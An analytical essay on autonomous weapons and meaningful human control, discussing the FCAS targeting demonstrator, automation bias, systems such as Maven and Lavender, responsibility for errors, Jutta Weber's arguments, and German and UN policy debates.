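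Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, examine an attempt to build human control into the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a network of fighter jets, drones and other weapons, planned for about 2040. Software would help its users observe, interpret, decide and act faster than an opponent. In 2019 Airbus and a German research institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, founded a working group on the project's ethics. The group considers a high degree of automation unavoidable, but believes an informed and accountable human can keep the whole system under control.

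The Ethical AI Demonstrator simulates how this might look. In one scenario, drones search for enemy air defences. Hälterlein and Weber study a screenshot of an aerial view in which the software has marked two vehicles as targets, with probabilities of 83 and 79 percent. It identifies the first as a Pantsir-S1, a Russian air-defence vehicle. An enlarged picture has red squares around its "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear beside the abbreviations for rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click on buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The designers want the operator to understand why the software selected the target, not just confirm it.

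If the percentages are accurate and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.83 × 0.79, or about 66%, so an operator who approves both attacks has about a one in three chance of hitting at least one wrong vehicle. This is not obvious from the screen, and Hälterlein and Weber suspect that exact-looking numbers make people more trusting. They also point out that the scene is unusually easy. On a busy street, the software would have to hide most vehicles to keep the screen readable. Someone would have to set the minimum probability for showing a vehicle, and the operator would see only the vehicles that met it.

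An operator can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the computer did not flag it. Hälterlein and Weber cite research that links the bias to mistakes in the Iraq War in 2003 (they give the year as 2004), when American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly jets, one British and one American. They also cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that neither training nor instructions to double-check can prevent the bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator may not solve the problem.

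Operators who use the buttons to check every target lose most of the speed for which the armed forces want the system, but without checking they have to trust it. Hälterlein and Weber add that even patient checking would not give real control. Operators can't tell from a red square around a radar how the software recognised it, and with neural networks even experts cannot follow the process in detail.

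### When there is time to check

The dilemma is strongest when an operator has only seconds, for example because an air-defence battery is about to fire. It is much weaker when the software saves search time. Suppose analysts need ten hours to find a launcher in drone footage, while a program finds it in one minute. If a person then spends half an hour checking the result, the army still gets its answer nearly twenty times faster.

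Most strikes on people from a kill list are of this slower kind. Weber remarks that crews can watch a target for days, which suggests that lack of time does not explain the civilians they kill. But commanders can create time pressure by demanding many targets. Schwarz and Renic quote a report that users of Project Maven, an American targeting system, may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. In a planned campaign, an army could avoid this by employing more people to check different targets at the same time, so thorough checking is mostly a question of money and patience. Extra staff would help much less against a single missile that arrives in twenty seconds.

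The complaint that nobody can follow how a neural network works applies whether decisions are fast or slow, but it seems too demanding. We also cannot follow in detail how an experienced human spotter recognises a Pantsir. We trust a spotter who has a good record in similar conditions, and we look for separate evidence, such as signals from the vehicle's radar. Seumas Miller likewise argues that unpredictability does not necessarily prevent meaningful human control. An operator with time could ask for the software's record and the evidence behind the green tick. These checks help little if the record and the evidence rest on the same bad source, which is a real danger with merged kill lists.

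### Can the commander still be blamed?

Hälterlein and Weber think it is inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors in such a system. This is fair to an operator who has 45 seconds and did not choose the threshold. But if responsibility simply spreads through an assemblage of people, software and data, a commander may hope to escape it too. The article leaves open how to assign responsibility.

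The theory does not have to lead to this result. If two officers sign an unlawful order, each is fully responsible even though the other signed too. International law already holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. Software is not a subordinate, so lawyers would have to adapt the rule, but a commander who uses a system with a known error rate has made a decision that a court can examine. The officials who bought the system and the engineers who set its threshold made decisions too. Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) goes further, extending the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic government.

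The theory becomes an excuse if it is used only to show that everything is connected. In 2016 Suchman and Weber guarded against this by insisting that the law must still single out human responsibility. To assign that responsibility, a court would need to know who set the threshold, who approved the system for use and how long the operator had for each target. A commander who keeps no such records makes responsibility within the assemblage harder to trace, and should answer for that as well.

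## What does Weber want done about these weapons?

In August 2026 Weber told the news agency epd that AI weapons need clear limits. She argued that ethical warfare with autonomous weapons is hardly possible, because algorithms represent a complicated reality badly yet decide about people's lives (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, 18 August 2026).

Governments could set such limits by banning a weapon, forbidding its use against people, or allowing it only where someone has time to check each target. Weber's writings contain arguments for all three, but these arguments are hard to reconcile.

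Her objections are also older and broader than the dispute over autonomy. Under Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, defence minister from 2019 to 2021, the ministry wanted drones that the German armed forces could arm. Weber argued in Universität Paderborn's *Technikforscherin Prof. Dr. Jutta Weber über die Gefahren von Kampfdrohnen* that remote weapons encourage unethical behaviour, violate international law and threaten democracy. People would have steered those drones, so a treaty that only restricts autonomy would not address this objection.

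### A campaign and a research network

Weber belongs to ICRAC, an association of scientists, lawyers and policy experts who want states to regulate robot weapons. It co-founded Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members also speak at the United Nations, where Peter Asaro delivered a statement on ethics for ICRAC at a General Assembly meeting in May 2025 and Matthew Breay Bolton spoke about human security and the natural environment. ICRAC's website lists another statement, on technical questions, under Weber's name but doesn't identify the speaker. Her own articles are a better guide to what she wants than ICRAC's demands, which she did not necessarily write.

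She also leads a German research network called "Meaningful Human Control". According to Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control*, the network began in April 2022 with about 2.25 million euros from the federal research ministry, and includes researchers from Bonn, Hamburg, Hanover and Ostfalia University. According to the author's note in Weber's 2024 article, she began leading it in 2024, so either the leadership changed or one date is wrong.

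The network funds fellowships for researchers from the Global South, and in May 2024 four fellows from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe met in Paderborn. One of them, Ishmael Bhila, stayed to write a doctorate with Weber. In *Ideologische Tötungsmaschinen*, an August 2026 interview in analyse & kritik, Bhila argues that the Global South has the most to lose in the struggle over regulation.

The network is also supposed to start public debate. From 29 November to 1 December 2024, Weber held a conference in Berlin with the Disruption Network Lab, an organisation that runs events on technology and politics. The conference, "Investigating the Kill Cloud", was about how AI is changing weapons and the international security order.

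### The politics of "Kriegsmatrix"

In "Kriegsmatrix", the IMI article of December 2025, Weber writes that Europe is arming because it fears the loss of Western dominance, and that politicians use the prospect of a Russian attack to justify the cost. She quotes the peace researcher Almut Rochowanski, who argues that the West supports Ukraine because Ukraine is fighting a rival great power, since otherwise the West would help victims of violence everywhere. This may be a fair account of Western motives, but those motives don't determine whether Ukraine needs weapons to defend itself.

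Weber blames the AI arms race partly on people who gain from it. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has compared the power of advanced targeting systems with that of tactical nuclear weapons. Weber considers it a myth that world domination depends on AI, and names Vladimir Putin and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who spread it. Governments act on this idea. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Weber cites a report that Americans had begun to discuss leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to faster AI systems. She would rather governments spent money on education, health care, jobs and reducing poverty, which she thinks protect civilians better than more weapons do.

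Weber also connects rearmament with what she calls martial masculinity. It is no coincidence, she writes, that Europe is arming while Bavaria bans gender-inclusive language, Hungary suppresses queer culture and Poland makes legal abortion almost impossible. But these examples only show that rearmament and the restrictions happened at about the same time. Denmark sharply increased its military spending in 2025 and extended the time limit for abortion the same year, so rearmament doesn't always come with a retreat from women's rights. Weber's narrower observation, that the people pushing these systems are mostly men in companies, armies and politics, could be true even if the larger theory is wrong.

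Weber is more specific about software updates, citing a Bloomberg report for the claim that the German start-up Helsing installs new software every week on drones already in use in Ukraine. She calls this trial and error, and writes that Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan serve as laboratories in which soldiers and civilians are the guinea pigs. She gives no source for Sudan. The updates fit her older idea of systematised tinkering well, though that idea described engineers improving robots that carried no explosives. But an update may help a drone cope with new Russian jamming or correct a fault that endangers civilians, so leaving the old software in place could be more dangerous than updating it.

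Weber suspects that armies also want autonomous weapons to shift responsibility. A commander who no longer has to decide alone can point to the machine's recommendation afterwards. She also asserts that under the Geneva Convention every military action must be attributable to a human being. She cites no article, and the conventions contain no such general rule. They do oblige states to search for and try people who commit grave breaches, which becomes difficult if everyone involved can blame the software.

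### The case for having such weapons

Supporters of European rearmament base their case on what opponents can do. Africa Eye Report's *Germany Pulled the Plug on Flagship FCAS Fighter Jet* describes how potential enemies are combining long-range missiles, electronic warfare and better sensors into layered air defences. European aircraft may not get through these defences without much better equipment, including autonomous drones that fly alongside a crewed jet. FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* calls FCAS, the European project to network such jets and drones, "key to European sovereignty in the 21st century".

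This argument also has a moral version. Ansgar Rieks, a retired German general, and a Professor Koch discussed the project in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview in Ethics and Armed Forces. On this view, an army with inferior equipment loses the means to act ethically. If it cannot stop an invasion, it can't protect the people behind its lines, however carefully it chooses its targets. This is a good reason to want effective weapons, but it does not show that a particular weapon has to select targets by itself.

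Jamming is a more direct reason for autonomy. A drone that needs a radio link may miss or crash when the enemy cuts the link, while one that can recognise its target can continue. Weber mentions this advantage, but only as a claim by the makers. She also cites a report that drones cause 70% of the casualties in Ukraine. She takes this to show how deadly the machines have become, but a Ukrainian commander could use the same figure to explain why the army cannot do without them.

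The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) reports that the main component of the Future Combat Air System, a new fighter, has since been cancelled after France, Germany and Spain spent nine years trying to cooperate. The argument about autonomy remains open, because other parts of the project and national programmes can go ahead without the jet. In a chapter published in 2025, Weber had also criticised the system for its effect on the climate and its use of raw materials. A piloted fighter without AI would also burn fuel and need scarce metals, so this criticism is a reason to build fewer aircraft of any kind.

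### A ban, or slower weapons?

Weber can consistently lead a network named after human control while arguing that such control fails at machine speed. If the law requires meaningful human control and a weapon is too fast for anyone to control, the requirement amounts to a ban on that weapon, just as requiring lorries to have working brakes keeps lorries without them off the road.

One problem is that armies decide for themselves what counts as control. Weber reports that the Israeli army says military lawyers review the targets its systems propose, but she suspects they often have very little time because there are so many targets. She thinks the army's assurance makes a technology that critics considered uncontrollable seem ethical. She also accuses the United States, Russia, Britain and China of arguing over the definition of autonomous weapons, probably to avoid regulation.

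Proper checking slows targeting more than armies want, so governments could require slower systems. If a rule required half an hour of checking for each target, the 50 targets that Gospel sometimes produced in a day would take 25 hours, which four people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The 37,000 people Lavender marked would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for a hundred reviewers. An army could manage this, but it would have to accept that some targets would move before anyone had approved the attack.

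More time would not solve everything because, as Weber points out, a soldier cannot check whether the training data were correct or what the software has "learned" since. Somebody else has to test this before the weapon reaches the soldier, and weekly updates make testing harder. To be 95% confident that a new version makes mistakes in fewer than one case in a hundred, testers need about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. They can run 300 stored pictures through a computer in minutes, but 300 realistic flights under jamming would be hard to carry out every week. A sensible rule could allow quick changes to navigation but require a new test whenever an update affects what the drone recognises as a target.

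A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out the systems that worry Weber most. She complains in her 2024 article that the debate about such weapons long distracted from military data analysis. Lavender might remain legal under a treaty against machines that attack by themselves, because a human formally approves its targets. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue in an interview on the German website netzpolitik.org (Kurz 2026, *Automatisierte Todeslisten*) that software like Lavender violates international law, and they call for its immediate shutdown.

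Weber's arguments support different rules for different weapons. They support a ban on attacking people because of a data profile alone, since spending more time on the same phone records won't reveal whether someone is a fighter. For vehicles and buildings, slower systems that use independent evidence would meet much of her criticism. Neither remedy suits a ship's defence against an incoming missile, because the target is a machine and delay could kill the crew. The political scientist Frank Sauer favours such context-dependent limits and thinks there are also solid security reasons for them. He considers it pointless to wait for the UN and wants Germany to adopt a binding national strategy.

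Even Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, favours a ban on letting AI decide to use weapons, according to Tageblatt's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026). Such a ban might cost a manufacturer little if AI could still find and rank the targets and a person only had to give the final order. In October 2026 Rheinmetall hired the ethicist Benedikt Bussmann. His interviewer in Jungbauer (2026), *KI im Krieg*, began by asking whether he was the company's fig leaf.

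### Germany and the UN talks

The German government has loosened its idea of human control. In 2020 it told parliament that the decision to use lethal force, and the responsibility for it, must remain with humans. The Bundeswehr promises "context-appropriate" human judgement and control in its new AI policy, but adds that control is not the same as interaction. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, reports that the defence ministry still insists that humans decide on the use of force, but would not give a general answer when asked which steps of an attack a human must decide.

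The ministry did give two examples. In one, a human activates a ship's defences, which then fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. In the other, a weapon fires on enemy positions without further human interaction to keep the enemy down during the rescue of soldiers cut off from their unit. The first is fairly easy to justify when the targets are missiles or drones, but an attack boat may have people aboard. The second is riskier because someone at the position may be wounded or try to surrender after the order is given. Human gunners may miss this too, but they can stop if they notice it. A rule could at least limit the area and make the permission to fire expire after a few minutes.

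The Bundeswehr (2026) still publicly promises that humans will make "the important decisions", but does not specify which ones are important. The Social Democratic MP Ralf Stegner called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's autonomous weapons on 5 December 2026 (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*).

Germany has also argued for more latitude at the UN talks in Geneva, where it said that a human does not need permanent direct control. In early September the 128 states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed on a non-binding text. It allows for treaty negotiations, but not before the convention's review conference in November. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night. The United States mainly wanted latitude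 on how humans exercise judgement, which Germany's new policy also leaves vague. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, complained that changes in the final hours had weakened both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians.

The legal scholar Christian Marxsen noted on 17 November that states had agreed on neither a ban on fully autonomous weapons nor a convention regulating military AI. Marxsen (2026) argues in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that Germany should press for international rules and that the idea of human control is still too vague.
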